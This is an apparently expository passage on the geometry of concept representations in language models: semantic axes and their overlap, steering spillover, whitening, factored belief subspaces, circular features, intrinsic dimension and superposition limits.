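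Scores can be correlated even when codes do not overlap, as the example of legal subject and formal style showed, so Kozlowski and colleagues also measured the angles between the axes. Many pairs of axes had a cosine below 0.05, and many others had one between 0.1 and 0.3. The cosines closely followed human associations. Across pairs of scales, their correlation with the survey correlations was 0.76.

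Kozlowski and colleagues then applied PCA to the word scores. The first three components explained between 40 and 55% of the variance. If the 28 sets of scores were unrelated and equally variable, three components would explain 10.7%, or roughly 17% after allowing for chance correlations among 301 words. In all three Gemma models, the first component was evaluation. The third resembled activity. The second was what they called "vibrancy" rather than potency, and its strongest scales were blank–colorful and bland–savory.

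### The axes in the middle layers

In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) studied the residual stream instead of token embeddings, using layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. For each of 360 words, and for each of the antonyms that defined 32 axes, they gave the model four short prompts, such as a request to define the word, and averaged the activation vectors into one. The words' scores on the axes again correlated with human ratings, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

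This time they also applied PCA to the 32 axes. This is a stricter test because the components of the axes depend on the angles between the axes, whereas word scores can have a few dominant components just because the words differ mainly in a few ways.

| What PCA analysed | Share held by three components | Share if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of 301 words on 28 axes, Gemma 3 embeddings | 40–55% | 10.7% |
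| Scores of 360 words on 32 axes, Llama middle layers | over 70% | 9.4% |
| The 32 axes, Llama 3.2 3B | over 45% | 9.4% |
| The 32 axes, Llama 3.1 70B | over 33% | 9.4% |

A shortage of dimensions cannot explain the overlap. The smaller Llama model has 3,072 dimensions and the larger one 8,192, so either could hold 32 orthogonal axes. Even randomly chosen directions would have typical cosines of only about 0.02 in the smaller model and 0.01 in the larger one.

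Kozlowski and Boutyline compared the three-dimensional subspace with the one from the survey using canonical correlation analysis, which rotates both to find the best match, and found high correlations in all three dimensions. Without rotation, only the first component, evaluation, corresponded closely to its counterpart in the survey.

### Steering one feature and measuring another

Overlap between axes matters more if it affects the model's behavior. Later layers could in principle correct for it, as in the example of stones and dogs. If they did, steering a word along one axis would not change its ratings on the others.

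In both studies, the researchers asked the model whether it associated a word more with one adjective or its opposite, and wrote the start of the model's answer so that the next token would be one of the two adjectives. They compared the probabilities of the two adjectives with and without steering. In the 2025 study, they moved the word's token embedding along an axis by 35% of the embedding's length, then rescaled it to its original length. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, made the model more likely to call winter kind.

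In the Llama experiment, the change to the activation vector w was

w′ = w + 0.33‖w‖f̂

where f̂ is the axis scaled to length 1. Kozlowski and Boutyline added it only at the positions of the rated word, which occurs once in the question and once in the unfinished answer. They did not alter the final position, from which the model predicts the adjective. Steering therefore could not directly push up the score of an output word, and could affect the answer only through the model's representation of the rated word.

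Spillover onto other scales increased with the cosine between the axes in every model tested. In the smallest Gemma model, it averaged about 10 percentage points for the most closely aligned pairs, so later layers do not fully correct for the overlap. The experiment does not show how much of the spillover comes from the geometry itself. A model might also infer in later layers that a beautiful thing is probably kind, and since the cosines follow human associations, that inference would produce the same trend. One could separate the two explanations by removing the "kind" component from the "beautiful" axis and steering with the remainder, because any effect on kindness would then have to arise in later layers.

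Spillover was much weaker in the 70B model than in the 3B model, but steering also had about a tenth of the effect on its target scale. The weaker spillover may therefore mean only that the larger model is harder to steer, not that it separates these features better. For example, if steering shifts its target scale by 30 points and another scale by 9 in a small model, and by 3 and 0.9 points in a large one, spillover is 30% of the intended effect in both.

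An effect can also look small when measured in probabilities. Doubling a probability of 0.01 adds only one percentage point, although it is a large change in the model's preference. In Qwen3 1.7B, another open model, many spillovers appeared near zero because the starting probabilities were close to 0 or 1, but this cluster disappeared when Kozlowski and Boutyline measured changes in log-odds instead. The angles are better evidence on the effect of model size, and the 70B model's axes do share less variance (over 33%, against over 45%). This hints at somewhat greater separation, though the two figures come from different relative depths, and noisier axes would also lower the share.

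### Whitening and causally separable concepts

If overlap is unwanted interference, one remedy is to change how angles are measured. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from how a language model scores each possible next word, which is by multiplying a context vector λ by the word's unembedding vector γ. Replacing every γ with Aγ and every λ with (A⁻¹)ᵀλ, for any invertible matrix A, leaves all the scores unchanged but can change the angles between the γ vectors. Training therefore gives no reason to measure those angles with the ordinary dot product, and an analyst needs some other principle for choosing an inner product.

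Park and colleagues require concepts to have orthogonal directions if they are causally separable, meaning that they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because all four combinations exist: "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine". English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, since a word can't be changed into both languages at once.

They could not list enough concepts to fix the inner product directly, so they assumed that separable concepts are uncorrelated among words drawn at random from the vocabulary. Knowing that a random word is French, for instance, reveals little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption is about the vocabulary, where each word counts once, and French texts could still mention men more often. It leads to a family of inner products, from which they chose the simplest:

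⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀC⁻¹v

where C is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors. This is the same as whitening the vectors with C^(−1/2) and then using the ordinary dot product.

"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" tested 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, mostly grammatical changes such as "accept" to "accepted", along with translations, gender and capitalisation. After whitening, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions were mainly related concepts, such as different changes of verb form. The ordinary dot product also separated concepts fairly well in Llama 2, but in Gemma-2B it showed little connection with meaning, while whitening still worked.

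They also steered the model by adding C⁻¹ times a concept's unembedding direction to the context vector. This added vector is orthogonal, in the ordinary sense, to the directions of separable concepts. Adding the vector for gender raised the probability of "queen" relative to "king" but did not affect the choice between "king" and "King". After "Long live the", adding a moderate multiple of it made "queen" the most likely next word. The intervention came after the last layer, so no later layer could mix the concepts again.

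### What whitened angles measure

Near-orthogonality after whitening is weaker evidence for separate codes than it appears. As in the analysis of PCA, C = AKAᵀ, where A holds the codes and K is the covariance matrix of the strengths, here taken across the vocabulary. With as many features as dimensions, the whitened inner products between the codes are

AᵀC⁻¹A = K⁻¹

The whitened cosine depends on how the features are distributed over words, not on how the model arranged their codes. The codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" have a cosine of 0.6, but if the two features are uncorrelated, their whitened cosine is exactly zero. If two features have a correlation of 0.5, their whitened cosine is −0.5, whether their codes started out orthogonal or nearly parallel.

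Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) showed that orthogonality after whitening can also appear where it has no meaning. In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, they applied a related analysis of categories by Park and others to emotions and to nonsense groups such as "toaster, penguin, jelly". After whitening, words for joy scored near zero on the direction for sadness, although opposites should score negatively. The nonsense groups also looked orthogonal, as did concepts in a random, untrained unembedding matrix. Whitening pushes vectors apart, and even random vectors are almost orthogonal in a high-dimensional space.

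This criticism affects later work that relies on the method. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), for example, treats near-zero whitened products as a sign of approximate separability and larger ones as a sign of association between concepts. The larger values are more informative, because random directions would not produce groups of related concepts like those Park and colleagues found. The criticism also does not undermine their steering results, because they measured changes in the model's predictions.

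### Overlap as a source of generalisation

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, gave the classic argument for overlap. If a network stores each item as a pattern across many units, orthogonal patterns prevent interference between items, but they also prevent automatic generalisation. A person who learns that chimpanzees like onions will think it more likely that gorillas do too. A network with similar patterns for the two apes generalises in the same way automatically. If learning adds a multiple of the chimpanzee vector to the weights that detect liking onions, the gorilla's score rises in proportion to the dot product of the two vectors. Hinton and colleagues call the same effect interference when the items are unrelated.

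Kozlowski and colleagues extend this argument from items to features, but the extension needs care. Hinton and colleagues consider what happens if the network learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike onions. To treat a liking for onions as specific to chimpanzees, the network needs one group of units with the same pattern for all apes and another group whose pattern differs between species. The items overlap because they share the first group's pattern. The two groups contain different units, so their codes are orthogonal. Generalisation therefore requires overlap between items that share a feature, but each feature can still have its own code.

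In small artificial networks, correlated features can be represented either at right angles or with overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that when features came in correlated pairs, the networks put the two features in each pair at right angles, which reduces interference when both are active. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), correlated features overlapped in a way that reflected shared structure in the data, and the presence of related features helped the network reconstruct a given one. Overlap is harmful if the network has to tell apart two features that often occur together, but useful if many features depend on a few common factors.

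The main evidence that overlap is useful information in language models comes from comparing whitened and unwhitened embeddings. Whitening lowered the average correlation between word scores and human ratings by about 20%. Kozlowski and colleagues think this is because whitening removes shared variance that people rely on in their judgements.

The decrease is real, but it does not show that overlapping codes caused the better agreement. For example, if two features have variance 1, correlation 0.5 and orthogonal codes, and their strengths in a word are x and y, then the word's dot product with the first code is x before whitening. Afterwards it is proportional to x − 0.5y, so its correlation with x falls from 1 to √(1 − 0.5²), or 0.87, even though the codes did not overlap. Whitening also magnifies directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise.

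Human ratings are not a neutral standard either. If people who like something rate it as kinder, softer and wiser than it is, a model that mixes these features will match their ratings better than one that keeps them separate. A close match is useful for predicting how people judge words, but it doesn't show that the features are separate or that they should be mixed.

The two sides mostly studied different features. Whitening assumes that features actually vary independently across the vocabulary, which is reasonable for gender and language because they are close to uncorrelated. The assumption fails for evaluative scales. Scores on these scales were substantially correlated across the entire Gemma vocabulary, even though the scales can vary independently, since a thing can be both soft and cruel.

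The two sides also disagree about what counts as the same representation. Yao and colleagues argue that the versions of the linear representation hypothesis differ in how they answer this question. Steering experiments avoid the question because they measure the effect of adding a particular vector, and they are the best evidence that the overlap between evaluative axes affects a model's behavior.

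### A shared good/bad component

Another objection is that the word pairs used to make the axes can also differ in whether they describe something good or bad. "Kind" and "cruel" differ in kindness, but being kind is also good and being cruel is bad, and "wise" and "foolish" have the same problem. Averaging ten pairs cancels the quirks of individual words, but it doesn't remove a difference that runs in the same direction in every pair.

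Suppose each scale has its own code sᵢ, all of these codes are orthogonal to one another and to a good/bad direction g, and every vector has length 1. If the antonyms for every scale also differ by an amount β along g, the measured axes are sᵢ + βg, and the cosine between any two of them is

β² / (1 + β²)

With β = 0.5, the cosine is 0.2, in the middle of the range that Kozlowski and colleagues observed for their more closely aligned axes. Completely separate codes could therefore produce cosines of this size. These codes could also produce the spillover, because steering with such an axis makes a word better as well as wiser, which affects the model's choice between "kind" and "cruel" because they also differ in goodness.

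Park and colleagues argue that the difference between the representations of two paired words leaves out concepts that merely correlate with the target. If French texts were mostly about men, a probe trained on texts might use gender to detect French, whereas the difference between a word and its translation would not contain gender. But this method requires pairs that differ only in the target concept, as "king" and "roi" nearly do. Such a pair may not exist for kindness, because being good is arguably part of what "kind" means.

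For a scale such as soft–hard, one could test the objection by balancing the word pairs, so that the soft word is the positive one in half of them ("gentle" and "harsh") and the hard word is the positive one in the other half ("flimsy" and "sturdy"). If the overlap with kind–cruel remained, softness and kindness would share something beyond general approval; otherwise, the overlap came from the choice of words.

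A shared good/bad component can't explain all of the structure, though, because by itself it would produce only one large component among the axes. In Gemma 3, the second and third components also had recognisable meanings, and in Llama, the match with the survey extended over three dimensions.

### Shared factors and mixed scales

Compression favours what correlated features have in common. If two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8, the best single dimension keeps their sum and discards their difference, which preserves (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90%, of their total variance. If the features were uncorrelated, one dimension would preserve only 50%. With many correlated scales, the leading dimensions likewise represent the common factors. Evaluation comes first because so many scales vary with it. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, such a factor also has a large singular value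 and is learned early.

Language models have enough dimensions to keep the differences as well. In the Llama models, more than half of the variance among the axes may lie outside the first three components. Some of that variance is noise, but the models can presumably distinguish kindness from wisdom. An individual scale such as kind–cruel thus combines shared factors with a component specific to that scale. Many scales share the same factors, so they overlap, and the third premise is false of them as measured.

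The models may use a separate code for each factor. The evidence is strongest for evaluation, which was the first component in every Gemma model and matched the survey without rotation in Llama. The evidence for the other two factors is weaker because it only places them within a three-dimensional subspace. That doesn't establish which directions in the subspace, if any, the models use as separate codes.

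## Factors that receive subspaces of their own

Evaluative scales such as kind–cruel overlap because they share factors, but this does not show whether the factors themselves have separate codes. That is hard to test with ordinary text because nobody has a list of the factors behind it. Researchers have therefore trained transformers on artificial sequences generated from hidden factors they chose.

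### When separate tracking loses nothing

Suppose a text has two hidden factors, its language (French or English) and its subject (sport or politics). After a few words, a reader thinks the text is French with probability 0.9 and about sport with probability 0.2. If these beliefs are independent, the probability that it is a French text about sport is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and the probabilities of the other three combinations can be calculated in the same way. The reader can therefore remember just the first two probabilities and work out the joint probabilities from them.

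The saving from keeping separate beliefs grows quickly with the number of factors. A belief about a factor with three states takes two numbers, because the three probabilities sum to 1. N such factors have 3^N joint states, so a full table of probabilities takes 3^N − 1 numbers, while separate beliefs take 2N. With five factors, the full table takes 242 numbers and separate beliefs take 10. With ten factors, the counts are 59,048 and 20.

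Separate beliefs are enough only if they stay independent as new tokens arrive. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, call factors conditionally independent if, for every token x, the rule for updating the joint belief splits into one rule per factor:

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

Here T(x) is the matrix that updates the joint belief when x appears, and the tensor product ⊗ means that each factor's matrix acts only on the belief about that factor. So beliefs that are independent before a token remain independent after it, and a model that tracks the factors separately can predict the next token as well as one that tracks the full joint belief.

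Conditional independence still allows one factor to influence another. For example, the subject might change more often after a French word than after an English one. The reader sees whether the word was French or English, so can still update the two beliefs separately.

### Five hidden processes

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences from five hidden processes running side by side. At each step, every process emits one symbol. Three of the processes have three possible symbols, and the other two have four. Each combination of five symbols becomes a single token, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, plus one that marks the start of a sequence. In one possible numbering, token 347 stands for the symbols 2, 1, 2, 0 and 3. The model receives only the token's number, so it has to learn that tokens have parts from the sequences themselves.

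To predict the next token, the model needs a belief about the current state of each process, and each belief varies in two dimensions. Five separate beliefs would therefore take up 10 dimensions. The joint belief would take up 242, and capturing 95% of its variance would require 135 of them.

The main model had four layers and 120-dimensional activation vectors. Before training, about 100 principal components accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream. During training this number dropped below 10, then levelled off at 11, close to the prediction for separate beliefs. Linear regression recovered all five beliefs from the vectors. Models with 480 dimensions behaved in much the same way, which suggests that the result did not arise only because 120 dimensions are too few to represent the joint belief.

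Counting dimensions does not show whether the codes are orthogonal. The two features in the example of stones and dogs take up two dimensions, as orthogonal codes would, but their codes are 53 degrees apart. To measure the angles, the experimenters first had to find each factor's subspace.

### Varying one factor at a time

To find a factor's subspace, Shai and colleagues fixed the symbols of the other four factors and generated a batch of sequences in which only that factor's symbols varied. They subtracted the batch's average activation vector, which removes the contribution of the fixed factors. Then they pooled many of these batches and applied PCA, and the leading components spanned the subspace.

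They compared two subspaces through their principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later one is the smallest among directions orthogonal to those already used. If the smaller subspace has k dimensions,

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + … + cos²θₖ) / k

This is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The animal and plural codes would score 0.6², or 0.36.

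Over training, the overlap measured on each factor's first two components fell sharply for all ten pairs of factors. Two random planes in a 12-dimensional space overlap by about 0.17 on average, so chance alone would not bring the overlap to zero. The subspaces still overlapped beyond the first two components. The dimensions needed for 95% of each factor's variance added up to 14, but the pooled data for all five factors needed only 12, so some minor directions probably serve more than one factor.

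This is the best evidence for the third premise. The model encoded the factors in nearly orthogonal planes, although the training data didn't label them. An attention head that kept only one of these planes would read one factor and very little of the others.

It is much weaker evidence for the fourth premise. PCA on ordinary sequences gave the number of dimensions, but the separation into factors came from holding four known factors fixed, which nobody can do with natural text. Plain PCA might well have failed to separate them, because three of the processes have identical settings. If the model gives those three equal variance, their principal components can be any mixture of the three.

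The token embeddings were a more favourable case. Their matrix had about 12 non-negligible singular values, the number needed to represent the five symbols separately (two dimensions for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol one). Successive principal components grouped the tokens by their symbols for particular factors. Each combination of symbols occurs exactly once in the vocabulary, so the symbols are uncorrelated, as PCA requires. Even so, the experimenters needed to know the true symbols to tell which component corresponded to which factor.

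In a second experiment, each process depended on the symbols of the processes before it, which made the factors correlated but kept them conditionally independent. The model again needed only 10 dimensions for 95% of the variance, and regression again recovered all five beliefs. Correlation alone therefore does not force a model to track factors jointly. The experiment provides less evidence about the angles between subspaces, because the vary-one method does not work here: changing one factor's symbols also changes how later factors behave.

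### When separation costs accuracy

A third experiment broke conditional independence by replacing a fraction ε of the tokens with random ones. Suppose that two factors are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that a token gives the values of both, and that half of all tokens are random. After the token "1, 1", the probability that both factors are 1 is 0.625. Each factor alone has a probability of 0.75 of being 1, and multiplying these gives only 0.5625. Genuine tokens are correct about both factors, so a token that is correct about one is more likely to be correct about the other. Separate beliefs about each factor cannot represent this dependence, so their product is too low.

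At every noise level, the models' representations shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, even though more dimensions would have allowed better predictions. They later expanded, and expanded more when there was more noise. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the final result differed only slightly from the noiseless one. With 50% replaced, the models used many more dimensions, but the distribution of variance still looked more like the separate form than the joint one.

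Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a built-in bias towards separating factors, but a more general explanation is possible. In the theory of Saxe and colleagues, networks learn the strongest statistical patterns first, and in this experiment the beliefs about single factors may be stronger patterns than the links between them. If so, a model should learn a strong link between two factors as early as the factors themselves. Whatever its source, the bias does not depend on attention, since recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time, also came closer to representing the factors separately, though less sharply as they grew wider.

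### The fractured entangled representation hypothesis

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesize that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to produce much less orderly representations, which are both fractured and entangled. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept through several unconnected mechanisms, each used in different contexts. It is entangled if mechanisms that should be independent affect one another.

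The main evidence comes from two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing which ones to mutate. The second had the same architecture but started from random weights and was trained to copy the finished picture by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. In the Picbreeder network, left–right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and adjusting a single weight could change the mouth or make the skull wink. In the copy, symmetry appeared only at the output, and adjusting a weight distorted the picture in ways that had no evident meaning.

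One objection is that the copy's features might look separate after a rotation. Kumar and colleagues tried PCA, which is a weak check because PCA can itself mix separate features. They also changed the weights in random directions, which favours no particular set of axes. Under these changes, the Picbreeder skull again varied in meaningful ways and the copy did not.

The findings of Shai and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues are compatible, although Shai and colleagues present theirs as grounds for the optimism that Kumar and colleagues question. In the five-process data, the factors combine freely, so tracking each one helps with sequences that never occurred in training. The second skull network had only one picture to fit, and it could do so just as well by learning the two halves of the skull separately. Kumar and colleagues think training on many skulls might lead a network to represent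 symmetry once.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence for language models comes from behaviour. GPT-3, a model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 each time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. It may have had different mechanisms for stationery and poultry, although a wrong answer does not show which mechanism produced it. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They reply that a model can answer correctly and still have a fractured representation, as with the perfect copy of the skull. That is true, so only an examination of the model's internals can test the hypothesis.

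### Separate factors in pretrained language models

The five-process experiment differs from language in several ways. Every token in the experiment carries information about every factor, whereas most properties of text are irrelevant to most words. The experiment also had only a few factors, which were conditionally independent by design. If each three-state factor needs its own plane, a model with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 2,048 orthogonal planes.

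In *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models*, Zhang and Marin-Llobet (2026) looked for separate factors in ten existing models, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They wrote documents that switch between English and German every three sentences and change topic every four. The two factors are the number of sentences since the last language switch and the number since the last topic change. For each factor, they averaged the activation vectors at each of three values (0, 1 and 2) and took the plane through the three averages.

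They then removed one plane from the vectors and trained new linear probes on what remained. The table gives the share of above-chance accuracy that each removal destroyed, averaged over the ten models.

| Factor the probe reads | Its own plane removed | The other plane removed |
|---|---|---|
| Time since language switch | 84% | 1.6% |
| Time since topic change | 57% | 2.8% |

The planes are not orthogonal, despite this apparently clean separation. The smallest angle between them averaged 54 degrees, compared with 80 for unrelated planes in the same space. The codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" happen to be almost exactly 54 degrees apart too, and they show how removal can be selective even when codes are not orthogonal. Removing the plural code p leaves the part of the animal code orthogonal to p, which has length 0.8, and a new probe can still read the animal feature from that part.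 Selective removal therefore shows that two features do not lie in the same subspace, but not that either has a code of its own.

The two factors combined almost additively, meaning that changing one shifted the average vector by nearly the same amount whatever the value of the other. Departures from additivity made up 10% of the variance among the nine average vectors, one for each combination of values. Sampling error alone would give about 5%, and shuffled labels gave about 50%.

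How the models use these planes is less clear, and nobody has yet shown that the language factor can be changed independently. Zhang and Marin-Llobet shifted vectors within the language plane from one value towards another, and a probe then read the new value 94% of the time. But when they tested one such shift, from value 1 to value 2, on the models' output, it did not consistently affect whether the models continued in English or German any more than an equally large shift in the topic plane did.

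Both experiments needed labels or control over the factors, but Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to find subspaces without either. Levinson trained a sparse autoencoder, grouped its directions into low-dimensional subspaces, and checked whether the activations in each subspace formed a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. On a small transformer trained on five hidden processes, the method found all five, though it accounted for only 61% of the variance in the true beliefs on average.

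The method produced 13 candidates in the language model Gemma 2 9B. For five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single direction did. This was not true of any of the three randomly assembled groups. The candidate for grammatical person (first, second or third) also scored highest in a steering test, but most other candidates scored no better than the random groups. Levinson treats the result as preliminary.

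### Codes that need several dimensions

Beliefs about a three-state process fill a triangle, so no single direction can represent them. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) propose a test of irreducibility to distinguish such cases from pairs of one-dimensional features that an analyst has merely grouped together. A feature is reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they split into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent in this way, while a list of dog breeds, with one direction per breed, might split into parts that are never active together.

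A circle passes the test. However the axes are rotated, knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are never independent. Most points also have two non-zero coordinates, so the circle does not split into features that are active one at a time.

Real data rarely meet such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measured how close a feature comes to them. For independence, they tried many rotations and recorded the lowest mutual information between the two coordinates, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They applied the measures to 1,000 groups of similar directions from a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-2. They had already picked out three groups by eye because their points lay on circles in the right order. These groups, for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century, ranked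 9th, 28th and 15th respectively. The circles were usually clearest in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the group was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

Irreducibility is a statistical property, so a model could have an irreducible circle that it never uses. Engels and colleagues therefore gave models questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of 49 questions about days and 143 of 144 about months, and Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 and 125. In each model, they replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and set everything else in the vector at that token to its average. In the early layers, this moved the answer towards the correct answer for the new day almost as much as replacing the whole vector did.

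The circle intervention usually also had a larger effect than swapping the top five principal components. That comparison is not quite fair, because the swap left the rest of the vector unchanged, and that part could still indicate the original day. In a further test that moved the vector to points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle, which neither coordinate determines by itself. How steering along one axis of the plane changes the day would therefore depend on where the vector started.

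GPT-2 has the same circles but answered only 8 of the 49 questions about days and 10 of the 144 about months, so the ability to do calendar arithmetic cannot be the reason that circles form. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, trace them to word counts. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mostly on the interval between them. If it depended only on that, the leading dimensions of word vectors trained on these counts would be waves:

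wᵢ ∝ (√λ₁ cos θᵢ, √λ₁ sin θᵢ, √λ₂ cos 2θᵢ, √λ₂ sin 2θᵢ, …)

where θᵢ = 2πi/12 for month i. The first two coordinates form a circle, and the later ones add smaller ripples.

PCA thus spreads one feature, the time of year, over several components. The sine and cosine in each pair also have equal variance, so PCA does not determine a unique set of axes within a pair. With four seasons evenly spaced on a circle, the first component might separate spring from autumn. After a rotation of 45 degrees, it would separate spring and summer from autumn and winter, and an analyst could easily label that component "warm". The choice between these axes is arbitrary because the whole plane encodes the season.

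The circle remained when Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from the table. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also vary with the season, and a month's co-occurrences with these words are enough to place it on the circle. A feature that many words share is a strong statistical factor, so compression is likely to keep it.

Some newer methods treat a multi-dimensional code as a single unit. The method in *Structuring Sparsity*, a 2026 paper on vision models, reconstructs each activation vector from a few low-dimensional subspaces instead of the single directions used by a standard sparse autoencoder. A whole colour circle can then activate as one unit (*A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, 2026). A standard autoencoder has to cover the circle with many directions or keep a few directions active almost all the time.

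### Intrinsic dimension

The waves also appear for other sequences. PCA gives the number of dimensions in the smallest flat space that holds most of the variance, while the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify a point on the curve or surface itself. Years in history form an open curve with an intrinsic dimension of one, although the curve bends through many dimensions.

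A common way to estimate it is the TwoNN method, which compares each point's distance to its nearest neighbour, r₁, with the distance to its second nearest, r₂. If the points have roughly even density locally and the intrinsic dimension is I, then

P(r₂/r₁ > μ) = μ^(−I)

On a line, half of all points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. That share falls to a quarter on a flat sheet and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. Fitting the dimension I to the observed ratios of the two distances gives the estimate.

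Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, applied both measures to the vector for the last token of each sentence. In Pythia models of different sizes, the intrinsic dimension was in the tens and hardly depended on model width. The number of principal components needed to explain 99% of the variance grew in proportion to width, reaching the order of a thousand.

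To find out what intrinsic and linear dimension reflect, researchers generated 17-word sentences with 12 open slots and 50 possible words for each slot. In one version, every slot varied independently. In others, groups of two, three or four neighbouring slots varied together, which left as few as three independent choices. Both dimensions rose with the number of independent choices. Shuffling the words of each sentence, which destroys the meaning but keeps the vocabulary, lowered the intrinsic dimension and raised the linear one.

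They conclude that intrinsic dimension reflects meaning and linear dimension reflects the surface form of the text. A second result supports the claim about form. In seven of nine models, the linear dimension was closely correlated with how poorly a standard compression program could shrink the text, with coefficients of at least 0.86, while the intrinsic dimension showed no significant correlation in any model. The claim about meaning is less secure, because shuffled sentences also differ from the models' usual input, which might lower the intrinsic dimension for other reasons. Training provides some support for it, since the drop in intrinsic dimension for shuffled text appeared at about the same time as the models began to improve on language tasks.

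*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) reports that in transformers for proteins and images, the intrinsic dimension of the representations rises in the first layers and then falls, and that the semantic structure of the data emerges at the end of this first peak.

Neither the linear dimension nor the intrinsic dimension measures how many features a representation has. In the five-process experiment, the linear dimension came close to the 10 dimensions that the five beliefs need because each belief filled a plane. In a language model, the linear dimension changes with the model's width even when the text is the same. The intrinsic dimension can miss features. If singular and plural nouns form two tight clusters, a word's nearest neighbours are all in its own cluster, so the difference between singular and plural adds nothing to the estimate. A representation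 with an intrinsic dimension of ten can therefore have thousands of yes-or-no features, with any angles between their codes.

### What t-SNE and UMAP maps preserve

Curved structure is one reason researchers often plot activation vectors with non-linear methods. The two most common are t-SNE, which van der Maaten and Hinton introduced in 2008, and UMAP, which followed in 2018. Both are designed to place points on a flat map so that neighbours in the full space stay neighbours.

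In t-SNE, every pair of points gets a similarity pᵢⱼ in the full space, which falls off quickly with distance, and a similarity qᵢⱼ on the map, which falls off more slowly. The method moves the points on the map to minimise

Σ pᵢⱼ log(pᵢⱼ / qᵢⱼ)

t-SNE weights each pair of points by their similarity in the original data, so it heavily penalizes placing close neighbours far apart on the map but only lightly penalizes placing distant points close together. UMAP builds a network that links each point to its nearest neighbours, then lays it out by pulling linked points together and pushing random other points apart. Both methods preserve local neighbourhoods fairly well, but cluster sizes and the distances between clusters are much less reliable. Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson showed in 2016 that t-SNE can produce clumps from random noise if the analyst sets the neighbourhood size too low.

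Even a genuine cluster is a group of similar texts, whereas a code is a direction or subspace. Suppose an analyst records many occurrences of "stone", "dog", "stones" and "dogs", and each occurrence lies close to the average vector for its word. Each point's nearest neighbours are then occurrences of the same word, so either method will show four separate clusters, whether the codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" are orthogonal or 53 degrees apart.

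Two continuous features with orthogonal codes, such as formality and sentiment, may fill a region evenly and produce no clusters. In their usual form, both methods use only the distances between points, so rotating the whole space leaves the map's structure unchanged, and no axis of the map corresponds to a fixed direction in the model. To measure the angle between the codes for animacy and number, for example, the analyst has to use the original vectors and compare the difference between "dog" and "stone" with the difference between "stones" and "stone".

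## More features than dimensions

The five hidden processes that Shai and colleagues studied needed ten dimensions, and the model had 120, so it had room to keep every factor separate. Ordinary text includes an enormous number of people, places, idioms and programming errors, but even the largest residual streams have only tens of thousands of dimensions. If a model represents more features than it has dimensions, the third premise cannot hold for all of them.

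### The limit on separate axes

Orthogonal vectors are linearly independent, and a space with d dimensions holds at most d linearly independent vectors, so at most d features can have orthogonal codes. Rotating the space doesn't raise this limit because rotation preserves angles, and whitening doesn't raise it because the limit is d under any inner product. PCA and ICA each return at most d components, so when there are more than d features, both methods must omit or blend some of them, however much data the analyst collects.

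It is also possible to calculate how much overlap is unavoidable. Suppose m codes have length 1 and form the columns of a matrix A, so that AᵀA contains all their dot products. The eigenvalues of AᵀA sum to m, and at most d of them are non-zero, so their squares sum to at least m²/d. That sum equals the sum of all the squared dot products, to which the codes' products with themselves contribute m. For the average code, the squared overlaps with all the other codes must then add up to at least

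m/d − 1

If 7,680 features are represented as unit vectors in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2, the squared cosines between one feature and all the others must sum to at least 9 on average. Spread evenly over the 7,679 other features, this is a cosine of only about 0.034 with each. The overlap between any two features can therefore be small, but it can't be zero for every pair. The number of directions that fit into a space with every cosine below a small fixed value grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

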